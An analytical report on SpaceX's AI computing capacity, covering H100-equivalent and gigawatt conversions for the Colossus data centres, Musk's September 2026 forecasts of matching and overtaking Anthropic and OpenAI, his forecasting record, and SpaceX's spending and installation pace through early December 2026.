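# Computing power as the obstacle to SpaceX overtaking OpenAI and Anthropic, September 2026

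## The companies, the prediction and how computing power is measured

SpaceX is an American rocket and satellite company led by Elon Musk. It has also made artificial intelligence (AI) models since February 2026, when it bought Musk's AI company, xAI. Its Grok models compete with those of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. All three companies depend on computing power, or "compute", meaning the AI chips running in data centres that they use to build and operate their models.

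On 24 September 2026 Musk wrote on X that he was cautiously optimistic about having a model in the class of Anthropic's Fable or OpenAI's GPT-6 within two to three months, and that SpaceX could lead the field in about six. Forbes Italia's *Musk sfida OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026) reported both forecasts. The deadline for the first is late December 2026, and for the second around late March 2027. Musk also said in the same exchange that it was extremely hard to bring huge amounts of compute online quickly. *马斯克：若保持强劲加速度，SpaceXAI约6个月后就能领跑* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, covered the exchange more fully. If compute determines who has the best model, his timetable depends on how fast SpaceX can install chips and how many it keeps for itself.

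In July, Musk acknowledged that SpaceX was behind, calling Anthropic "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026).

### The three companies

Musk founded xAI in 2023. It took over X, the former Twitter, in March 2025, and SpaceX acquired the combined company effective 2 February 2026. These dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft of the prospectus for its sale of shares to the public. Because the companies were already under common control, SpaceX recast its past accounts as if the companies had been one business. The "AI segment" in those accounts therefore combines the data centres, Grok and the social network, so its spending is not the same as spending on models.

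SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026. In its first earnings report as a listed company, it reported second-quarter revenue of $7.8 billion (Nusca, 2026). Its AI division is now called SpaceXAI. SpaceX also agreed to pay $60 billion for Cursor, a fast-growing AI coding platform, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The Cursor and SpaceXAI teams now develop models together.

Most of SpaceXAI's compute sits in two SpaceX-owned data centre complexes in the Memphis area, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development. Since May 2026 Anthropic has also rented from SpaceX, which hopes to overtake it.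 By November SpaceX was making more than half its revenue by renting compute to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026).

### What a frontier lab does with its chips

Making a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. In training, software repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until the model predicts its training material well or succeeds at the tasks its developers set. One chip would need centuries, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands. A model's training compute is the total computing work that goes into making it. The compute of a fleet of chips is a rate, the amount of work it can do in a given time, so on paper 100,000 chips do in 30 days what 30,000 chips do in 100.

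The final training run, which produces the released model, often uses only part of a company's chips. xAI trained Grok 2 in 2024 on 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips rented from Oracle. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that xAI had roughly ten times that much computing power by the end of that year. Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024, but the largest training run it disclosed in 2025 used 32,000.

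Much of the rest goes to experiments. Researchers train smaller models to test ideas about data, design and training methods before they commit a large cluster for months. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's compute for research and development in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Experiments and training together make up research compute.

Labs also use compute for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and in 2025 it split its compute about evenly between research and inference, after giving research the larger share in 2024. A lab with fewer customers could match OpenAI's research compute with a considerably smaller fleet, which comparisons of whole fleets don't show.

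### From chips to H100-equivalents

The chip counts that companies announce are often nearly useless for comparing their computing power. An AI chip from 2026 can do several times the work of one from 2022, and Google and Amazon design their own chips, which differ from Nvidia's.

Epoch AI therefore converts every fleet into H100-equivalents (H100e). The H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The method, as Epoch AI (2026) describes it, takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second (8-bit numbers are short, imprecise ones that chips process quickly), divides it by the H100's figure, and multiplies by the number of chips:

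H100e = number of chips × (chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ 1,979 trillion)

By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 chip, which Anthropic uses in large numbers, equals about 0.66 H100e, Google's TPUv7 about 2.3 and Nvidia's GB200 2.53. A million chips could therefore equal anywhere from about 660,000 to 2.53 million H100e, depending on which of these they are.

Nvidia lists a rack of 72 GB200 chips at 720 petaFLOPS (quadrillion operations per second) at 8 bits, or 10 per chip, and gives the same figure for a rack of GB300s, the next version. These are "sparse" rates, which apply only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The "dense" rate, without that shortcut, is 5 petaFLOPS per chip. Epoch AI uses dense rates throughout, including 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100. Anyone who repeats the calculation by dividing Nvidia's sparse figure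 by that H100 rate will get double the correct result.

H100e is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ from these, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* acknowledges. In practice, memory or the network between chips often limits performance. H100e also uses 8-bit speed, which doesn't reflect every improvement in a chip. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the GB300 has the same 8-bit speed as the GB200 but better memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, at 15 dense petaFLOPS against 10. A company that runs its models at 4 bits therefore gets more from a GB300, even though both chips have the same H100e.

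### A worked conversion

SpaceX has reported a mix of 110,000 GB200 and 440,000 GB300 chips for Colossus 2. Each chip performs 5,000 trillion operations per second, compared with 1,979 trillion for an H100, so it counts as 5,000 ÷ 1,979, or 2.53, H100e. The 550,000 chips together equal about 1.39 million H100e.

The same chip count can be converted into IT power, the electrical power that a site's computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Each chip shares a rack with processors, memory, switches and fans that also use power, so Epoch AI divides the server's full power by the number of AI chips inside. This gives 1,833 watts for a GB200 and 1,944 watts for a GB300. Epoch AI then multiplies by a typical factor of 1.14 to account for computing equipment outside the servers.

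| | 110,000 GB200 | 440,000 GB300 | Both | 550,000 H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100e per chip | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 1.00 |
| Total H100e | 278,000 | 1,112,000 | 1,390,000 | 550,000 |
| Server power per chip | 1,833 W | 1,944 W | 1,922 W (average) | 1,275 W |
| IT power per chip | 2,090 W | 2,216 W | 2,191 W (average) | 1,454 W |
| Total IT power | 230 MW | 975 MW | 1,205 MW | 799 MW |

So the mix needs about 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. The main uncertainty is the factor of 1.14, for which Epoch AI allows a range of 1.00 to 1.35. That range would put the total between 1.06 and 1.43 GW. SemiAnalysis lists an "all-in" figure of 2.12 kilowatts per GB300, about 4% below the value in the table, so the central estimate looks sound.

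The last column shows the difference between 550,000 new chips and 550,000 H100s. The new chips have two and a half times the computing power and draw one and a half times the electricity. A company would need 1.39 million H100s and about 2 GW to match them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the worldwide total at more than 15 million H100e, so a completed site of this kind would hold somewhat under a tenth of that.

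### Gigawatts, and whose gigawatts

AI companies now usually describe their computing capacity in terms of electrical power, partly because electricity is scarce and partly because they can give the figure without revealing which chips they have. But it measures computing power only indirectly, and two labs with the same number of gigawatts can have very different amounts of computing power. In the example above, a megawatt of IT power supports about 1,150 H100e with the newer chips and 690 with H100s. For Trainium2 the figure is about 750.

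A data center's power can also be measured in several ways. Chipmakers publish a thermal design power, which is roughly the most a chip can draw continuously; for the GB300 it is 1,400 watts. IT power covers all the computing equipment, and total site power adds cooling and electrical losses. The ratio of total site power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, and Epoch AI uses values from 1.1 to 1.7. A headline could therefore give the power of the 440,000 GB300s in the example as 0.6 GW (chips alone), 1.0 GW (IT power), or anything from 1.1 to 1.7 GW (the whole site). Even specialists can be unsure which measure a published figure uses. Epoch AI gives 90% odds that OpenAI's published gigawatt figures refer to IT power and 10% that they refer to total site power.

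SpaceX reports another quantity, "nameplate" compute, which was 1.4 GW at the end of June, according to *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (Sataua, 2026). Nameplate capacity is the maximum for which equipment is rated, and it can exceed what is running. The glossary in SpaceX's prospectus defines power usage effectiveness, "gigawatt-scale" and the watt, but not nameplate. It is unclear from the term alone whether the figure includes cooling or racks that have not been switched on.

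### Money

Spending is often the only figure available, but it is the least reliable guide to compute. Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about 42% of what OpenAI spent, yet an internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's data centre power capacity at the end of that year at roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so little of the cost had reached the annual bill. Its Amazon and Google chips may also be cheaper, or the two figures may rest on different accounting. The memo's estimate also deserves some caution because it comes from a rival.

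Owners and renters also pay different prices. In August 2025, long-term cloud contracts cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per H100e per hour. Google, which designs its own chips and pays no margin to a cloud company, probably paid less than $1.

SpaceX spent nearly $16 billion on AI infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, as Sataua reported, but that figure is hard to convert into computing power. Chips are only part of the cost of a data centre, which also includes servers, networks and buildings, and money spent in one quarter may buy capacity that starts work in a later one. SpaceX's claims about how quickly such investment pays for itself are also hard to test, because the company did not say on its August earnings call whether the costs in that calculation include power equipment, cooling, land and financing, or only the chips (Bavto, 2026).

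### Compute owned, rented out and used

A company's purchases are a poor guide to how much computing power its researchers can use. By Epoch AI's central estimates, Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, and about 3.4 million of them were running. Its AI lab, Google DeepMind, could use about 1.6 million, roughly a third of what Google owned. Google rented out part of the remainder to other companies and used the rest to run its own products.

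Part of that gap is due to delay, since chips count as sold once the manufacturer delivers them, but the servers may still need to be assembled, transported and installed. Epoch AI assumes a lag of half a quarter to two quarters. CoreWeave used to need around three months to get from delivery to first revenue, but had cut this to weeks by late 2025. New generations of chips can take longer to install than planned. In early 2025, overheating racks reportedly held up many GB200 installations for months after the hardware arrived.

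For SpaceX the sum runs as follows:

compute used for its own models = compute owned and running − compute rented out + compute rented from others

The last term is small, since xAI has rented only modest amounts from cloud companies, but the middle term is substantial. In a prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX describes training its next model, Grok 5, at Colossus 2 while selling Anthropic access to capacity at both Colossus sites. Every chip in those contracts still counts towards SpaceX's nameplate total, even though Anthropic is using it.

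By "used" compute, Epoch AI means the compute available to a lab, whether or not the chips are busy at a given moment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google also sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own data centres, and the estimates for the two labs can shift by around 10 to 25% depending on whether those chips are counted as the labs' compute.

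## What Musk said was hard

Musk made his remark about computing power at the end of a short exchange on X, while arguing that SpaceX would overtake its rivals. When he posted the two-to-three-month forecast on 24 September, a user replied that it was over for SpaceXAI because Anthropic and OpenAI would have something better by then. Musk answered that SpaceX would keep accelerating, according to IT之家. He wrote that its AI effort was three years old, against six for Anthropic and ten for OpenAI, and that it would take the lead in about six months if its "second derivative" stayed strong. He added that intelligence far beyond what a class of tasks needs is worthless, and that it would be absurd to put a mind like Newton's in a toaster. He then wrote "Hardware is hard" and called bringing vast computing power online in a short time an extremely tough challenge, but said SpaceX had shown exceptional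 skill at it and would only get better.

Forbes Italia links to the posts with the two forecasts. Their ID numbers, which encode the time of posting, put them 37 minutes apart, so the six-month forecast looks more like a quick retort to a critic than a planned announcement. Forbes Italia leaves out the remarks about the toaster and hardware. IT之家 keeps "Hardware is hard" in English but translates everything else into Chinese, so it is weak evidence for the nuances of Musk's wording.

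### A forecast about acceleration

In calculus, the second derivative measures how quickly a rate of change is itself changing. If a lab's progress is like the distance a car has travelled, the first derivative is the car's speed and the second is its acceleration. Musk was conceding that SpaceX was behind but claiming that it was speeding up. That is an answer to the critic in principle, because a lab that only matches its rivals' speed never closes the gap.

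Together, the two forecasts imply that SpaceX would have to speed up greatly. NDTV reported that Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June. If Musk meant that model, SpaceX would match it in late November or December, about six months after its release. To lead the field in late March, SpaceX would then have to cover more than nine months of Anthropic's progress in three or four months, roughly two and a half to three times Anthropic's pace. This estimate assumes that Anthropic keeps a steady pace, and it counts only the models Anthropic has released.

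Comparing the labs' ages does little to support such a pace. A late entrant can build on what other labs have published and buy better chips than they had at the same age, so it should progress faster in its first years. It gets less of that help once it catches up with the leading labs.

The toaster remark also weakens the forecast. If extra intelligence has no value beyond a certain point, leading the field matters less, and SpaceX could claim success with a cheap model that is good enough. Axios described a market like that in August, with price becoming a decisive advantage for many users. But customers' willingness to buy such a model is no reason to expect SpaceX to have the best one by March.

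### Obstacle or advantage

Jin (2026), in *SpaceX собирается выпустить ИИ уровня GPT-6 и Claude Fable* on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes hardware as a separate problem that Musk had named, but also reports his view that SpaceX had already proved highly effective at solving it. Taken alone, Musk's sentence about computing power sounds like an admission that SpaceX didn't have enough of it, and Jin's description of the problem comes closest to that reading. InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни виходу ШІ рівня GPT-6 і Claude Fable* (2026), from a Ukrainian news site, lists computing infrastructure among the main advantages Musk is betting on. It bases this on SpaceX's expansion plans and doesn't report the hardware remark, so it interprets his strategy more than his words.

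Musk's wording supports the second reading. The difficulty he described applies to anyone installing that many chips, and the only company he mentioned in connection with it was SpaceX, which he praised. He gave SpaceX's age as the reason it was behind and continued acceleration as the condition for taking the lead, without mentioning a chip shortage in either case. He seems to have meant that the difficulty protects SpaceX from competitors because SpaceX is good at installing chips.

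Musk had made a similar argument in February, when he said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that people who had lived in "software land" were about to get "a hard lesson in hardware", because power plants are very difficult to build. He also dismissed such people as having "never done hardware in their life", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*. In May Peter Diamandis, the executive chairman of the XPRIZE Foundation, wrote that Musk needed to control the best hardware but didn't need to run the best model, according to IBTimes UK's *'xAI Is Half The Age Of Anthropic, OpenAI Is Four Times Older'*. Musk replied that he would never give up on making the model the best.

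Computing power may still be an obstacle for SpaceX, because a task that is hard for every company is hard for SpaceX too. SpaceX could install chips faster than anyone else and still have too few running by December. By Mowshowitz's account, Musk also said in the February interview that SpaceX and Tesla would have to make power turbines themselves, which suggests that he expected the same bottlenecks to affect his own companies.

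Musk also told his xAI staff at a meeting in late 2025 that the rapid scaling of computing and data over the next two to three years would determine the long-term winners, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Has an Optimistic Message for xAI Staff*. If he was right, and SpaceX is as good at building data centres as he believes, one possible reason it is behind Anthropic is that it used too little of its computing power for its own models. Musk didn't offer that explanation in the September exchange.

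None of the four reports of the exchange quotes Musk as saying that SpaceX was short of chips. Forbes Italia reports that in the same month he backed a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI development needs to slow down. Backing it seems at odds with a promise to keep accelerating, but the warning concerned the dangers of the technology, not a lack of hardware. Musk made a blunter admission only in November, when he reportedly told staff that SpaceX was falling behind (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*).

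### What he had said in July and August

In September 2025 Musk wrote that "winning was never in the set of possible outcomes for Anthropic". He took this back on 9 July 2026 and said that no company had released a model as good as Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, according to *'I was clearly wrong'* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com's reprint of a Washington Examiner report. He also expected Anthropic to have Mythos 2 ready soon. The critic in September made much the same point when he said that the rivals would have moved on.

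This admission deserves more weight than most of what Musk says about his own products, because it went against his interests. SpaceX had been a listed company for less than a month and had launched its own Grok 4.5 only the day before. But he also had a reason to be polite, since Anthropic had become a customer in May. eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* describes his tone softening from then on. In the same July post, he promised never to cut Anthropic off in a way that would hurt it badly. Only a supplier could make that promise, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk saw himself as the one without computing power.

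On SpaceX's August earnings call, Musk told investors that data centres were a "trivial problem" compared with the daily work of his rocket engineers, and likened SpaceX's advantage to the New York Yankees playing a children's baseball team, Sataua reported. Seven weeks later he called the same work extremely hard. The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because on the call he was comparing data centres with rockets, and in September he was answering someone who thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would stay ahead. Both times he claimed that SpaceX builds data centres unusually well.

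The claim is open to doubt. Musk did not name the rivals he was comparing SpaceX with, and Sataua points out that SpaceX is a relative newcomer to a business that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have long dominated. Musk also conceded more about computing power on that call than in the September posts. He gave a "tentative target" for the capacity online at the end of 2027, then immediately cut it by a quarter to allow for delays. He also said SpaceX expected a very significant percentage of Nvidia's chips "next year" (2027). Those chips would arrive too late for the model he forecast for the end of 2026, and SpaceX would have only a few weeks to use even the earliest of them before late March.

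### What his forecasts are worth

Musk can see the results of training runs before outsiders do, and a model due in two to three months is probably in training already, so his first forecast may rest on real test scores. The six-month forecast also depends on what OpenAI and Anthropic do, and he knows little more about that than other well-informed people. He also has a reason to be optimistic, since SpaceX's share price and its ability to recruit researchers depend partly on whether people believe Grok can win.

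Musk has often missed the dates he predicted, though not always. Forbes Italia notes that in the 2010s he repeatedly predicted fully driverless Teslas, which are still not widely available to the public, and that in 2011 he said a person could reach Mars within a decade.

His AI forecasts have slipped as well. In April 2024 he guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human by the end of 2025, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk thinks we’ll have AI smarter than any one human*. In June 2026 he still put this one to two years away, according to NDTV. At the staff meeting in late 2025 he suggested that xAI might reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human abilities) as soon as 2026. He tied this to Grok 5, which was then due early in 2026. In mid-August, Benzinga (2026) still described Grok 5 as an upcoming model.

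Musk has been more consistent about when he expects to catch up. In March the forecaster Peter Wildeford estimated that xAI was about seven months behind Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Musk replied that it would "catch up this year", Teslarati reported. His September forecast of a Fable-class model by late December roughly matches that. His forecast of a lead is more recent. In May he made the same argument that SpaceX was young, but asked his critics to see where things stood in three years, according to The American Bazaar (2026). In September he shortened that to six months.

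In late June he also promised a new model "trained completely from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, 钛媒体 reported in *马斯克：SpaceX计划今年每月发布一个全新的人工智能模型*. SpaceX kept to the monthly pace at first, with Grok 4.5 in July and Grok 4.6 in August, but the releases alone don't show whether it trained each model from scratch.

| Date of forecast | What Musk forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
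| 2011 | A person on Mars | about 2021 | Missed |
| April 2024 | AI smarter than any one human | end of 2025 | In June 2026 he put it one to two years away |
| Late 2025 | Grok 5 | early 2026 | Missed; still upcoming in mid-August |
| February 2026 | Space the cheapest place to run AI | August 2028 to February 2029 | Not yet due |
| March 2026 | xAI catches up with the leaders | end of 2026 | Not yet due |
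| June 2026 | A new model every month | monthly to December 2026 | Releases in July and August |
| September 2026 | A model in the class of Fable or GPT-6 | late November to late December 2026 | Window still open in early December |
| September 2026 | SpaceX leads the field | about late March 2027 | Not yet due |

At least one outsider was more optimistic than Musk. Gene Munster, managing partner of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management, predicted in August that Grok would take the lead by January, Benzinga reported. He pointed to Grok 4.6's jump from eighth to fourth place on a leaderboard run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But rank is a poor measure of how far behind Grok remains, and Axios judged in the same week that the frontier labs were still in the lead.

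The September forecasts will also be hard to score. Musk named no test for whether a model is in the class of Fable or GPT-6, and he said that SpaceX would have such a model, which could mean an unreleased one. The six-month forecast was conditional, so if SpaceX isn't leading by March, he can say that the acceleration didn't hold.

His record on computing power is harder to judge, because the deadlines for his boldest forecasts about it have not passed. In February he told the Cheeky Pint interviewers that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 30 to 36 months, a forecast Fortune (2026) counted among his "signature bold predictions". Mowshowitz answered "No" and cited a prediction market that gave it a 19% chance. SpaceX made a more modest forecast that can be checked sooner, telling investors in August that it expected to pass two gigawatts of nameplate capacity by the end of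 2026.

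## What SpaceX reported it had built and planned

On 25 September 2026, the day after his forecasts, Musk listed on X the chips at SpaceX's two Memphis sites. Colossus 1 had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s (a version of the H100 with more memory) and 30,000 GB200s. Colossus 2 had 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s, as 卜 reported in *马斯克放话：Colossus 2部署的英伟达芯片年底或增加一倍* on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻. That comes to 230,000 chips at Colossus 1 and 550,000 at Colossus 2, or 780,000 altogether.

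Musk also said that another 220,000 GB300s would start work at Colossus 2 the following week, 220,000 in November, and 220,000 by the end of December if all went well. These 660,000 chips would bring Colossus 2 to 1.21 million and SpaceX as a whole to 1.44 million. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) also gives the 1.44 million total. The first 220,000, due in October, would bring SpaceX to a million, the number xAI had earlier planned to have in Memphis by 2026.

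The table converts these counts with the factors used earlier for Colossus 2. An H200 counts as one H100 because the two have the same 8-bit speed and draw about the same power.

| | Chips | H100e | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, H100 and H200 | 200,000 | 0.20 million | 0.29 GW |
| Colossus 1, GB200 | 30,000 | 0.08 million | 0.06 GW |
| Colossus 2, GB200 | 110,000 | 0.28 million | 0.23 GW |
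| Colossus 2, GB300 | 440,000 | 1.11 million | 0.98 GW |
| **Total, late September** | **780,000** | **1.67 million** | **1.56 GW** |
| With the October block | 1,000,000 | 2.22 million | 2.05 GW |
| With the November block | 1,220,000 | 2.78 million | 2.53 GW |
| With the December block | 1,440,000 | 3.33 million | 3.02 GW |

Colossus 1 holds almost 30% of the chips but only about a sixth of the computing power, because most of its chips are older. The autumn schedule would double SpaceX's computing power in three months. Musk described the September chips as deployed, but they may not all have been running.

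### What the gigawatts count

On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 1.4 GW of nameplate compute at the end of June, up from 1 GW in the first quarter and 400 MW a year earlier. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, expected over 2 GW by the end of 2026. On the next call, on 20 October, Musk raised that forecast to about 3 GW, then said the real figure would probably be between 2.5 and 3 GW. His October remarks come from 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese translation of the call, so the numbers are more reliable than the phrasing.

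The chip list suggests that "nameplate" means IT power, the electricity that computing equipment takes. On that measure SpaceX would reach 2.05 GW with the October block, which matches the August guidance, and 2.5 or 3 GW depending on whether the December block arrived in time, which matches Musk's October range. Nameplate can't mean the power of the chips alone, because even if all 780,000 drew the 1,400 watts of a GB300, they would account for only 1.1 GW in September, less than SpaceX had already reported for June. It probably doesn't include cooling either, since the full 1.44 million chips would then need at least 3.3 GW, more than Musk expected. Benzinga's summary of the fact sheet for SpaceX's share sale also uses the phrase "nameplate compute draw", which suggests IT power.

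The match could be partly coincidence, because the IT power of a given set of chips is uncertain by more than 10% in either direction. The match also doesn't show whether SpaceX counts racks it hasn't switched on.

### Three sizes of plan for 2027

SpaceX's targets for the end of 2027 range from under 10 GW to 20 GW, largely because they measure different things. On the August call, Musk said SpaceX's total might be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts". A total of 7.5 to 10 GW would fit that description, and SpaceX would have to add roughly 5.5 to 8 GW during the year to reach it from 2 GW. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) reported the target as "up to 10 gigawatts", which presented Musk's loose estimate as a maximum.

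Minutes later, Adam Jonas, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how confident Musk was of getting the permits, chips and turbines for his compute target. Musk answered with a target for power plants, cooling and electrical equipment. He said SpaceX was planning projects that added up to 20 GW, and that about 15 GW would probably be ready on time if a quarter of them ran late. He wanted far more of this equipment than the chips needed because a spare cooling system costs much less than a hall of idle chips. The 15 GW is therefore Musk's forecast of what SpaceX could power, and is little guide to how many chips it would have.

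In October he raised the compute target.

| Call | Figure for 2027 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| August | Closer to 10 GW than 5 | All compute online at the end of the year |
| August | 20 GW, with about 15 likely | Power, cooling and electrical equipment online at the end of the year |
| October | 10 GW | Compute added during the year |
| October | 13 GW | All compute at the end of the year, including about 3 GW from 2026 |
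| October | 20 GW | Power, cooling and related equipment added during the year |

Musk said he was fairly confident of the 10 GW and would be surprised by a total below 13 GW. He also saw a small chance of more than 20 GW of compute. That figure is easy to confuse with the power and cooling target, but it would mean about twice as many chips as he expected to install.

Even 10 GW is far more than SpaceX had added so far. It added 1 GW in the year to June 2026. If it finished 2026 with 3 GW, it would have added 1.6 GW in the second half of the year and would then have to add 5 GW in each half of 2027.

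The monthly pace Musk gave in October may not be enough to reach 10 GW in a year. He expected to install about 200,000 GB300s a month for the rest of 2026 and to continue at that rate in 2027, mostly with Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of AI computers. At a GB300's power draw, 200,000 chips a month come to 5.3 GW a year. To reach 10 GW at that pace, each Rubin chip would have to draw about 4.2 kilowatts of IT power, almost twice as much as a GB300. New generations usually draw more power, which may close some of the gap, but Musk's two figures agree only if the increase is very large or the monthly pace also rises.

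### Nvidia, and the cluster for Grok

SpaceX's plans depend on one chip supplier. Musk said in August that SpaceX had decided to build only on Nvidia hardware because he considered Vera Rubin the best design. Anthropic uses Google and Amazon chips, so it has alternatives if Nvidia runs short. Musk described SpaceX's claim on Nvidia's 2027 output as an "understanding", a looser term than "contract". The exclusivity may be temporary. The investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reported that on the October call SpaceX said chips from its own Terafab project would arrive in volume in 2028.

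Musk's account of what limits the industry changed between the two calls. In August he named memory chips, whose output he said was growing by about 20% a year while demand grew by 200% or more. In October he said power, cooling and infrastructure were more of a constraint than chips. He claimed SpaceX could build these faster than anyone else, and at some point perhaps faster than all other companies combined. He had called this work trivial in August, but in October he said he often spent four days a week in Memphis, working day and night to get Colossus 2 running.

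The most important item for Musk's forecast is a training cluster of 440,000 Vera Rubin units, due by the end of June 2027. He said it would be the most powerful in the world and would help Grok become possibly the best model, or at least a very competitive one. His September forecast puts SpaceX in the lead by late March 2027, about three months before that cluster is due. Either he thinks Grok can take the lead on the Blackwell chips already in Memphis, or his expectations had slipped a little in four weeks. Because the wording is a translation, the date is better evidence than the word "possibly".

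### Data centres in orbit

SpaceX also plans to put AI chips in space, where a solar panel produces about five times as much power as on the ground and no one needs to wait for a power plant. In January 2026 it asked the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million solar-powered data-centre satellites, according to *Musk predicts more AI capacity will be in orbit than on earth* (Ma, 2026). Musk expected the full plan to take about 10,000 launches a year, compared with SpaceX's record of 165 orbital launches in 2025. The chips would need protection from radiation, and the satellites would have to send enormous amounts of data to the ground, though Deutsche Bank considered these to be problems of engineering more than of physics. Each satellite, called Starmind, is essentially a Vera Rubin rack of 72 chips, and SpaceX expects to launch the first in 2027. It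 would take about 3,000 of them to carry as many chips as one of the 220,000-chip blocks at Colossus 2. In August Musk expected Starship, the rocket meant to carry the satellites, to fly at least once a day within about a year. By October, after its first flight to orbit, he expected only one launch a week at some point in the first half of 2027 and two a week in the second. The satellites will come too late to affect which company has the best model in March 2027.

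### Spending

SpaceX's capital expenditure, its spending on lasting assets such as data centres, chips and rockets, has grown about as fast as the company's targets. It spent $20.7 billion in 2025, $12.7 billion of it on AI, and $10.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $7.7 billion of it on AI (Phillips, 2026, *The Eye-Watering Sum SpaceX Spent Last Year Reveals What’s Really Coming Next*). In the second quarter it spent $18.4 billion, including roughly $15.8 billion on AI. After those results, analysts sharply raised their forecasts of future spending, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026), published by S&P Global.

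Johnsen had said to expect two more quarters of spending at a similar level, and third-quarter spending was in line with that. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) put total spending at $19.6 billion. The AI segment, now called "Super Intelligence", spent $16.4 billion of it, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, SpaceX spent about $40 billion on AI, three times as much as in all of 2025.

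On the October call, SpaceX said it would spend $35 billion to $40 billion in the fourth quarter, roughly double the third-quarter figure, as EconoTimes reported in *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026). That would bring the year's total to between $83 billion and $88 billion, compared with the roughly $70 billion analysts had expected. The increase makes the October targets more believable because it commits SpaceX to paying for a faster expansion within weeks, but it doesn't prove that more chips will be running by December.

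SpaceX would need to spend still more to reach 13 GW. Cape Fear Advisors estimates the cost at $225 billion or more in 2027, or about $22.5 billion for each gigawatt added. Four quarters at $40 billion each would total $160 billion, some of it for rockets and satellites. According to Gerut, analysts before the October call had not expected SpaceX's annual spending to reach $197 billion until 2028.

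The AI business can't yet pay for its own investment. It made an operating profit of $431 million in the third quarter, its first since SpaceX went public, helped by new contracts to rent out computing power. Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of earnings before interest, tax and the falling value of its equipment, was just under $5 billion, or 30% of what it invested. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of June, mostly from selling shares, and can borrow more. In October it was reportedly renegotiating the price of a $40 billion plan to finance Nvidia chips after credit markets became volatile, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026). Investors expected a yield of about 7.75% on the debt backed by the chips, compared with an average of 5.855% on the bonds SpaceX sold after going public. SpaceX had not announced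 the plan in its results. A shortage of money probably didn't delay the autumn blocks at Colossus 2, but it could limit the 2027 expansion.

### How the autumn schedule had gone by early December

On 6 December Musk posted that Colossus 2's IT power would double in about 30 days, according to 钛媒体's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. The outlet put the site's current IT power at 1,246 MW, without giving a source, and calculated that doubling would bring it to about 2.5 GW.

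Under Musk's September schedule, Colossus 2 should already have been close to that. The October and November blocks would have brought it to 990,000 chips and about 2.2 GW of IT power. The 1,246 MW figure is close to the 1.2 GW needed for the 550,000 chips on his September list.

The outlet's number could be out of date, but Musk's claim also points to a delay. If Colossus 2 had been at 2.2 GW, doubling it would have meant starting up almost a million more GB300s in a month, five times the pace he gave in October. Doubling from 1,246 MW would take about 560,000, most of the 660,000 he had planned to spread over the whole autumn. So most of the chips due in October and November were probably not yet drawing power at the beginning of December.

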